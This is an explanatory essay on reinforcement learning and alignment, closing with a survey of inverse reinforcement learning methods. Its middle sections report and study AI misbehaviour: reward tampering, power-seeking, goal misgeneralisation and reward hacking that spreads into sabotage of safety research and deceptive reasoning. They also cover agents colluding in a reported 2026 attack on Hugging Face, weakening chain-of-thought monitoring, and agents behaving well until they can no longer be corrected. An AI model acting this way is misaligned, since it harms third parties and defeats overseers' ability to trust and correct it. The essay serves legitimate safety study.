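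Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If the researchers were AIs and effective compute kept growing about tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many at the same cost after roughly 15 months. They would still have to wait for their experiments to finish, and new chips would still have to be made in factories.

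### Can language models get there?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models are the wrong starting point. One of his arguments is that the longer an answer is, the more likely it is to contain a fatal error. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that the model can't recover from, a 10,000-token answer has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being right. This argument largely doesn't apply to reasoning models such as R1-Zero, because they can go back and correct their mistakes.

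LeCun's other argument is harder to answer. He points out that a small child learns how objects behave mainly by watching them, and that text leaves out most of this knowledge. He wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world and then plan with those predictions, with only a minor role for RL. He once compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels or rewards is the cake and RL is the cherry on top.

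Silver also doubts that imitating people will lead to superintelligence, but he draws the opposite conclusion about RL. He argues that a system that learns mainly from human data will tend to stay within what people already know. His best evidence is the self-taught Go program. Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. They consider it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. Today's models may also lack concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

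The developers who disagree can point to how much their models already do with human concepts. New proofs do not always need new concepts, and if RL-trained models can run for days and produce important mathematics, they may achieve a lot by combining what people have written. Genewein and colleagues also allow that, even if each model stayed near human level, millions of fast copies working together might achieve what no human organisation could.

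A practical difficulty for Silver's position is that AlphaZero could begin with random moves, but a language model needs a base model to start from, as Yue and colleagues argued. Currently, the most successful systems outside games start from human data and then use RL to go beyond it, as AlphaProof did. Nobody has shown that a system could learn to do science without human data, or that starting from human data must leave a system limited by what people already knew.

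## Does training on reward produce a system with goals of its own?

A system trained with RL can behave in the rewarded way for different reasons. Suppose a developer trains a model to repair software and rewards it when the repaired program passes its tests. The model's goal may be the reward itself, in which case it would take any chance to raise its score, including by interfering with the scoring. Its goal may instead be something that went along with reward in training, such as working programs or satisfied users. Or it may have no stable goal, only many habits that each apply in certain situations. Saying that a model has a goal here means only that assuming the goal predicts the model's behaviour well.

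If the tests are good and the model cannot access the scorer, it repairs the program in all three cases. Its behavior differs between the cases when the tests are poor, the scorer is accessible or the task is unfamiliar. These differences matter for the two-part proposal because a system trained on an ethical reward function might not adopt that function as an aim.

### Wanting the reward itself

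Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to control its own reward. In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera reads. The agent can test the two by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

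An example with invented numbers shows why the test is attractive. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent loses one step's reward if the test fails. If the test works, the agent gains an extra 0.4 on every step from then on, for a discounted total of 0.4 / (1 − 0.99) = 40. The test is therefore worth running if the agent gives the camera hypothesis more than about a 1.5% chance. After a successful test, the agent would want to keep the paper in place and stop anyone from removing it. More resources would always make this protection slightly more reliable, so the agent would end up competing with people for them.

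The argument has six assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does, plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer, and loses little by running the test. Its actions are varied enough to include some way of interfering, and it can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) had already listed wireheading, in which an agent takes over its own reward signal, among the sources of misalignment in RL, and had described ways to remove each source. The 2022 argument is convincing for an ideal planner like AIXI. Applying it to a language model requires assuming that RL produces that kind of planner, which is doubtful.

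### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputed that step in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a policy gradient algorithm such as GRPO, reward only determines how strongly each update reinforces the computation that led to an action. The network doesn't receive the reward as an input, and nothing in the formula requires it to represent reward or plan to get more. If a model has never interfered with its scorer, training has never reinforced interference. The model might avoid interfering, because the resulting reward could change its goals.

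Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of RL agents, draws a parallel with humans in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, even though their brains' reward systems would respond strongly to it. Some alcoholics take a medicine to stop themselves drinking, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

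Even if RL doesn't produce a desire for reward, it could produce other unwanted aims. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that a very capable system could learn misaligned goals that it represents internally and that generalise beyond its training. According to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, many pessimists instead expect a tangle of alien drives and rules of thumb that happened to earn reward in training and could lead to catastrophe elsewhere. Turner also expects many separate influences, each active in particular situations, but he finds this less alarming.

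Turner's argument shows that RL doesn't automatically produce a desire for reward, but not that such a desire is unlikely. A model trained in thousands of environments may earn reward for working programs in one and correct proofs in another. Producing whatever the scorer accepts is an aim that fits every environment. Language models are also trained on text about RL before their own RL begins, so they already have the concept of a scorer. Whether RL builds on that concept probably depends on how often attending to the scorer earns more reward than just doing the task well.

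### What the power-seeking theorem proves

An earlier paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), proves a result that people often cite as evidence that RL systems will seek power. In a simple case, an agent stands between two doors. The left door leads to one room and the right door to a hall with three rooms, and the agent must stay for good in whichever room it enters. If the rewards of the four rooms are drawn independently from the same distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal with a probability of 3/4. With 99 rooms on the right, the probability is 99%.

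The theorem generalises this by rearranging rewards. Whenever the left room is best, swapping its reward with that of a room on the right gives a reward function for which going right is best. In environments with enough symmetry of this kind, and for an agent that cares enough about the distant future, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open, in the sense that at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function do so. The paper defines the power of a state as the average return an optimal agent could get from it, across many reward functions. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single option, like the room on the left, so optimal policies tend to avoid being switched off.

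In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) found a similar pattern in simulation. They generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions each, computed optimal policies for half of them and used random policies for the rest. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less often. The next most useful was the number of states the policy could reach.

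None of this transfers directly to a trained network. The theorem is about policies that are optimal for their reward function, whereas a network is rarely optimal and may not be pursuing its reward at all. The theorem also covers only most reward functions, and developers could choose one of the exceptions, such as a reward for shutting down on request. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli in 2022 extended the result to many decision rules that are not optimal, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them to different outcomes. Applying that result to a trained network would still require showing that training sets the parameter in a way that resembles a random draw.

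Turner now thinks his work on power-seeking rested on a mistaken view of RL. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he writes that he misdirected "thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems because he believed that RL produces reward maximisers. The theorems still hold, and they give a reason to expect power-seeking from any system that plans well towards a fixed long-term aim, but they don't show whether RL produces such systems.

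### Goals that outlast their training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong aim. The reward function was correct, since it had always rewarded getting the coin, but in the training levels the agent could earn that reward just by going right. Placing the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels considerably reduced the problem.

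In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so it always made sense to collect them. When keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it could use.

CoinRun has one stage of training, but language models go through several. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to an early aim when a later stage rewards a different one. They trained agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes, for 3 million steps per stage. Twelve agents trained on just one object, and 96 trained on one object and then another. They then put two objects in each maze, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and recorded which one each agent reached first. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276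 possible pairs of 24 objects.

Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used each agent's choices on three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, similar to a chess rating. These scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents continued to favour features of their first object after training on the second.

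Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object reaches a fixed target. If all features are equally easy to learn, the target is 2 and every value starts at 0, two training sequences give the following results:

| Training | Blue | Diamond | Red | Cross |
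|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red diamond | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the old values remain because training on the red cross doesn't change them. In the third, the red diamond is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so its two features share an increase of only 1. "Diamond" and "red" each gain 0.5, which for "red" is half of what it would have got alone. The blue diamond is now worth 2.5 and the red diamond 2, so this idealised agent still prefers the object from its first stage, although only the red diamond has earned rewards since.

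The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases across 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. A version based only on the last stage of training was correct in 77.3% of cases. A version that left out the order of the stages was correct in 87.1%, so what an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order of the stages.

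The study's image-processing networks had 4.8 million parameters and were not pre-trained on human text. The study used one type of algorithm and one random seed for each training sequence. It is good evidence that RL can produce stable preferences that nobody specified, but these limits make it weak evidence about which preferences RL would produce in a language model.

### Reward hacking that spreads

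A language model can also pick up a broader pattern of bad behaviour from a faulty reward. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). They gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with RL in real Anthropic training environments that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating.

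The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to behave worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers gave it work on a codebase for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When asked simple questions about its goals, it privately reasoned about deceiving the questioner in about half of its answers. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

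The most informative result came from telling the model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers' explanation is that human text associates cheating with other bad conduct, so reinforcing forbidden cheating also reinforces the idea of being a bad character, and permission breaks this link. The reward and the rewarded behaviour were the same with and without permission, yet the models generalised very differently, so the reward function alone isn't enough to work out what a language model will want.

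The experiment was partly artificial because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments where cheating would work, so the rates do not show how often ordinary training goes wrong. The character reinforced by training also explains the result better than a simple desire for reward does, since sabotaging a safety project earned the model nothing.

### The Hugging Face incident

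In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

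This is some evidence that the agents had an aim like "produce whatever the scorer accepts", because an agent that cared only about the assigned task would have had little reason to study the scorer. But the agents read each other's messages, so the 700 participants aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence. METR also had to infer motives partly from what the agents wrote, and RL doesn't guarantee that a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its actions.

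*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that the agents continued to respect a boundary against manipulating people, while taking other out-of-scope actions that went against values they had learned in other settings. Pachocki attributes this to the limits of rewarding good behaviour during RL, which works well on average but depends on the situations that training covers. A single-minded reward seeker would presumably have manipulated people if doing so helped. The agents' behaviour looks more like a strong drive to succeed at the evaluation, combined with restraints that hold in some contexts.

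Pachocki also warns that a model that starts out with good values can learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves its objectives, if training rewards it for achieving very hard ones. He thinks this probably happened in recent incidents involving another company's model. He gives no details and has an obvious interest in criticizing a competitor, but the mechanism would apply to OpenAI's models too.

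### Measuring goal-directedness

It would be useful to measure how far a system pursues an aim without relying on its own account. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number: how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain aim than by assuming that it acts at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

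MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(action | state) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, E is the average over its behaviour, and n is the number of available actions. π_β is the predicted behaviour of an agent that pursues the aim with skill β. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Trying every β means a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed.

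In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing each direction with equal probability would score log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walked towards the cheese would reach the maximum of 0.69, as would one that always walked away, because consistently avoiding cheese also counts as goal-directed.

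MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, MEG fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, MEG for the true reward fell even for optimal agents, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. MEG stayed high when they instead calculated it for the aim that best fitted the behaviour, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower aim predicted this better.

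This method is hard to apply to language models. It requires running many policies in the system's environment, and the result depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any predictable system is perfectly "goal-directed" towards its own outputs, so measuring a language model's aims in terms of the text it writes would reveal little. If the model pursues an outcome the researcher didn't include, the score may be misleadingly low. A score also describes behaviour only in the situations tested. In CoinRun's training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end would have fitted the agent's behaviour equally well as goals.

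In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues used a more practical measure, which is how much of its capability a model uses when it has to do a whole task. They gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with blocks that required gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan. They also tested each part separately to see what a model was capable of. For example, if a model's separate skills should earn it 80 points on the whole task, random actions would earn none and the model earns 60, it has used three-quarters of its capability.

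Most models did not use their full ability. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. Since the goal came from the prompt, the study shows how persistently a model pursues an assigned goal, but not whether it has one of its own. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since used much more RL on long tasks.

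### Giving up the safety of imitation

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) that reasoning models lose an important safety advantage. A language model that mainly imitates human text learns human concepts, including their ethical side. When asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, GPT-4 doesn't suggest killing everything that could get it. Demski expects these concepts to fail if a system optimises hard against them, but they make a model useful without anyone having to define human values exactly. The more a model's behaviour comes from RL, the more important it is to get the reward right.

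He also worries about the chain of thought. A model trained by imitation uses its written reasoning roughly as a human reader would, because nothing has trained it to do otherwise. RL reinforces any text that leads to better answers, including patterns whose effect on the model has little to do with their meaning. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* adds that imitation puts only weak pressure on a model to exceed human ability or to plan ahead, while RL rewards both.

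Demski's post drew two main objections. The first is that models that reason in words may be safer than the alternatives if developers can keep the reasoning faithful, because people can then notice when a model's aims have gone wrong. Demski agreed that this was a promising direction. The second is that frequent feedback keeps a system's aims close to its tasks. A system rewarded only after a year of work has great freedom in how it earns the reward, and gathering power may help, but a commenter argued that such training would be too inefficient to compete. Demski answered that o1 is still a step toward chess programs, which learn from the final result.

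Later evidence partly supports each side. RL starts from the base model, and Yue and colleagues found that it mostly reinforced reasoning the base model could already produce. Much of the human influence should therefore survive at that scale. But Yu and colleagues showed that when only answers are rewarded, a model's reasoning can end up having little effect on them. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has tried not to train on the content of the chain of thought, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything there. Even so, OpenAI's evaluations indicate that monitoring the chain of thought is becoming less reliable. Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, are better at controlling their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. Demski was right that the chain of thought would become less reliable, although the pressure he described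 accounts for only part of the decline.

### Agents that learn mostly from experience

The loss would be greater in the agents that Silver and Sutton want to build. Byrnes thinks they are probably right about where AI is heading, but that their plan for controlling such agents would fail. He believes today's language models are mostly as friendly as they seem, because pre-training turns observations of people directly into behaviour, so a model trained on kind writing learns to write kindly. An RL agent that observes people being kind learns only a fact about people, and has a reason to copy them only if doing so helps it achieve a goal it already has. Most humans have innate social drives that make kindness rewarding in itself, but nobody knows how to write a reward function that would do the same for an RL agent.

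Byrnes objects that every combination of measurements and user feedback that could serve as a reward is open to reward hacking. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the tracker to a machine that shakes it, and an agent rewarded for approval could pressure the user to approve. A sophisticated method for choosing among a hundred signals doesn't help if a powerful agent could exploit every one.

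Silver answers, in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, that feedback would correct the agent early. If it made too many paperclips, people would be distressed and the reward would change in response. He adds that much more research is needed. This could work while the agent is too weak to manipulate its users, and the agent might acquire lasting good habits in that period. That is conceivable because early values persisted in Brown and Young's mazes, but the early aim there was simple and easy to reward. An agent that learns to avoid causing visible distress may care about people, or only about the signs of distress.

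The same ambiguity limits what Byrnes calls the usual debugging loop, in which developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. He expects the loop to keep working for a long time and to make developers a lot of money. But it fails once an agent can foresee that its developers will correct it, because an agent with the wrong aim then has a reason to behave well until they can no longer correct it. When a commenter suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable systems, Byrnes replied in April 2025 that the loop would probably soon fix the dishonesty of models like o3 without any new ideas. The Hugging Face incident suggests he was too optimistic about ordinary fixes, even for systems that developers can still switch off.

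Byrnes's argument depends on the agent being a far-sighted planner whose aims come almost entirely from RL. Restricting the agent to short-term rewards would reduce the danger but also remove its ability to make long-term plans, which is much of the appeal of learning from experience. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since some humans are both highly capable and kind. He has been trying to work out how the brain's social drives produce that result, but says he does not yet have an answer.

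## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from behaviour?

Byrnes has not found a way to write down the reward function behind human kindness. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would instead infer it from what people do. An IRL algorithm needs a record of behaviour, a description of the environment and a rationality model, an assumption about how a person's aims lead to actions. Four methods from 2000 to 2008 still shape the field, and they differ partly in their rationality models.

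### Rewards that make the expert optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the expert acts optimally and worked out which reward functions are consistent with that. Label the expert's action in every state a₁. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is a column of numbers, with one reward for each state.
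- P_a₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's action, and P_a is the same table for action a.
- γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a column unchanged when it multiplies it.

If V is the column of state values under the expert's policy, working backwards as before gives V = R + γP_a₁V, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. The condition therefore requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to a next state worth at least as much as the one any other action would lead to. The reward in the current state cancels because the expert gets it whichever action comes next. For the walker at the garden gate, who avoids the flower bed, the condition simplifies to 8.1 ≥ 10 − c, or c ≥ 1.9.

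Unfortunately, R = 0 always satisfies the condition. If every reward is zero, every value is zero, no action is better than any other, and whatever the expert does counts as optimal. Ng and Russell responded by preferring rewards that make the expert's choices clearly better than the alternatives. Their method maximises

Σ_s [ Q(s, a₁) − max over a ≠ a₁ of Q(s, a) ] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the expert's policy afterwards. The first sum is the margin between the expert's action and the next best one. R = 0 gives a margin of zero, so it loses to any reward with a positive margin, provided λ is small. The second sum favours simple explanations in which most states have no reward. Since doubling every reward would double the margin, the method also needs a limit on the size of each reward, as lecture slides from Brown University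 (2024) explain.

The margin rules out the empty answer but doesn't identify the true one. Suppose the neighbour knows everything about the garden except c and allows values up to 10. The margin at the gate is c − 1.9, and the penalty is λc. If λ is less than 1, the margin minus the penalty grows with c, so the method returns 10. If λ is greater than 1, it returns 1.9, the smallest value that makes the detour optimal. No choice of λ makes it settle on the true value of 3, because the walker would take the same detour whether c were 3 or 10.

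Mario Martin lists two further defects in his lecture slides. The method assumes the expert never makes mistakes, and it needs the expert's action in every state, but an observer usually sees only a few routes. Ng and Russell's third algorithm dropped the second requirement by estimating values from samples, but Brown University's slides describe this algorithm as an important first step that was not very practical.

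### Matching the expert's results

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) sought a policy that does as well as the expert's instead of trying to recover the true reward. A learner can find such a policy without knowing what the expert wants.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). In driving, one feature might be whether the car is in the right lane and another whether it has just hit something. The weights w are unknown. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy produces on average:

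μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). In the garden, the two features are arriving home and treading on the flowers, with weights of 10 and −c. Going round has feature expectations of (0.81, 0) and crossing has (1, 1), so their returns are 8.1 and 10 − c, as before.

Now suppose a learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any weights of length at most 1,

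|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

So the learner performs within ε of the expert on the expert's own reward function, whatever its weights are. To find such a policy, the algorithm goes through a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
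4. Otherwise, use RL to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds needed for the loop to end grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The designer can then choose a policy from the collection by hand, or have the learner pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations close to the expert's.

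The weights in the loop need not reflect what the expert cares about. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes them as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's attempts so far, which makes the method close to imitation. The driving experiment suggests that the weights can still be informative. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, always moving faster than the other traffic. The algorithm used 15 features, describing the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane, and ran for 30 rounds per style. The researchers then chose a policy by inspection.

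| Style | Time in collision, human | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Beside the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

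The last two drivers spent the same share of the time in collisions, but only one was trying to hit anyone. The weights show this difference, which a count of crashes would miss. The driver who returned to the road to hit cars has a large positive weight on collisions, while the one who ignored other cars has a collision weight near zero and a very large weight (0.81) on the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng note, however, that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

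### Allowing for mistakes

Real experts are inconsistent, which causes problems for both methods. Suppose the walker has a c of 3 but absent-mindedly crosses the flower bed on one walk in four. No c makes both routes strictly best. Feature matching still works if the learner mixes policies, but in larger problems many mixtures produce the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing among them.

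Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a rule. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average feature counts, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as even as possible. It expresses no preference between paths beyond what the data require. This distribution has a simple form:

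P(path) = exp(w · f_path) / Z

Here f_path is the total of each feature along the path, so w · f_path is the path's reward, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely, so mistakes can happen, but those that lose a lot of reward are rare.

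The algorithm fits the weights by comparing the expert's feature counts with those the model predicts. It raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more often than predicted and lowers the others. It stops when the counts agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds.

Under this rationality model, the walker's lapses help to determine c. If each route's reward is its return, the odds of going round are exp(8.1 − (10 − c)), or exp(c − 1.9). If she goes round on three walks in four, the odds are 3 to 1, so c is 1.9 + ln 3, or about 3.0. A known tendency to make mistakes therefore gives a definite value for c, whereas perfect behaviour gave only a lower limit. That value depends on the assumed tendency. If her choices were twice as sensitive to the return, the same walks would imply a c of 2.45.

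Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations:

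| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements were statistically significant but modest. Assuming that taxi drivers take the fastest route predicts most of what they do, and learning their preferences from about 1,850 trips added about six percentage points.

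The formula is exact only if each action has a single possible outcome, as turning left at a junction does. For other environments, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour, so it would be a poor fit for gambling.

### A probability for every reward

Maximum entropy still returns a single set of weights, however little evidence there is. If the walker goes round on every walk the neighbour sees, the best-fitting c is infinite, even if he has seen only one. A year earlier, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had published a method that avoids this by giving every possible reward function a probability. The observer starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each reward function seemed beforehand, and updates it with each action:

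P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ [ exp(αQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_a exp(αQ*(sᵢ, a)) ]

Q*(s, a) is the return, under reward function R, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The fraction is the probability that the expert chooses the observed action, and α measures confidence in the expert. The expert chooses at random when α = 0 and makes almost no mistakes when α is very large.

Suppose the neighbour considers three values of c equally likely and sets α to 1. These are his probabilities after watching the walker:

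| c | Chance of going round | After one detour | After three detours | After three detours and one crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

For the first detour, he multiplies the three prior probabilities of 1/3 by 0.13, 0.75 and 0.98 respectively, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The detours quickly rule out a walker who doesn't care about flowers, but they can never favour a c of 3 over a c of 6, because a walker with the higher penalty is always more likely to go round. A single crossing separates these two values better than all three detours, because a walker with a c of 6 would cross only about once in 60 walks.

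The neighbour may have to act before he is certain. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the average of the possible reward functions has the highest expected value. This holds because a fixed policy's value is a linear function of the rewards. In the garden where the path takes five steps and going round returns 6.56, the average c after three detours is 5.07, so he should go round. After the crossing, the average is 3.33, so crossing has an expected return of 6.67 and is slightly better. If the true c is 6, however, crossing returns only 4. He accepts that risk when he acts on the average, because a better result is more likely.

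Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's method also relies on a prior, though it leaves that prior implicit. If the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known, the method picks the single most probable reward function under a prior that puts most rewards near zero. They tested both methods in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, using experts that had not finished learning or that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately and produced policies that performed better.

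Ziebart and colleagues object to the rationality model, which is the action-based model in the taxi comparison. Suppose three routes lead to the same place, and the first two share their opening stretch. If all three are equally good, the model gives each opening 50%, so the first two routes get 25% each and the third gets 50%. This bias can even make a worse route the most likely. If the first two routes each earn 0.5 more reward than the third, they get 31% each and the third gets 38%. The maximum entropy model compares whole routes and gives the third only 23%.

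People may choose one turn at a time rather than compare whole routes, so this is partly a question about psychology. The taxi data favour maximum entropy, under which the drivers' actual routes were typically about 2.9 times as probable as under the turn-by-turn model. The models agree in the flower-bed example, which has only one choice between two routes.

### Larger problems

Every method described so far depends on someone listing the right features or states. If nobody has listed the flower bed, no weight can represent how much the walker cares about it. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) used a neural network as the reward function, which could learn its own features from demonstrations. It also replaced the sum over all paths in the maximum entropy formula, which is impossible to compute for a robot arm, with an estimate from sampled movements. These changes let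 IRL handle robots controlled directly through the forces at their joints.

Bayesian methods have a different computational problem. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the space of reward functions and visits more probable ones more often. At every step it must check whether its current policy is still optimal for the new rewards, and update it if not. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes ValueWalk, which moves through possible values of Q* instead. This avoids having to solve a planning problem to get from rewards to values. ValueWalk can calculate the rewards from Q* by subtraction, since the reward for an action is its Q* minus γ times the average value of the next state.

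### Copying actions or inferring aims

A learner could skip all this and copy the expert. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to maximise

Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over the recorded pairs of states and actions. Pre-training a language model has the same form. Behaviour cloning needs no model of the environment, no features and no rationality model, and it can work very well if there are enough data.

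Behavioural cloning is weak in states the expert never visited. If a cloned driver makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. After the first mistake, it may be in a position that good drivers never get into, so the data don't show how to recover. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that any learner confined to recorded behaviour has this problem, even one that infers a reward. To learn how to recover, the learner must also be able to try actions and see what follows, or calculate what would follow.

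Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches in a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The grid was divided into 64 regions, a few of which gave a reward. Their algorithm needed only a few demonstrations to come close to the expert's performance. A learner that repeated the expert's move wherever it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more, because the reward can be described with 64 numbers, while the expert's behaviour requires a move for each of 16,384 squares. But IRL also had a considerable advantage in this comparison, because its learner was given the regions and the exact effects of every move, which the copying method could not use.

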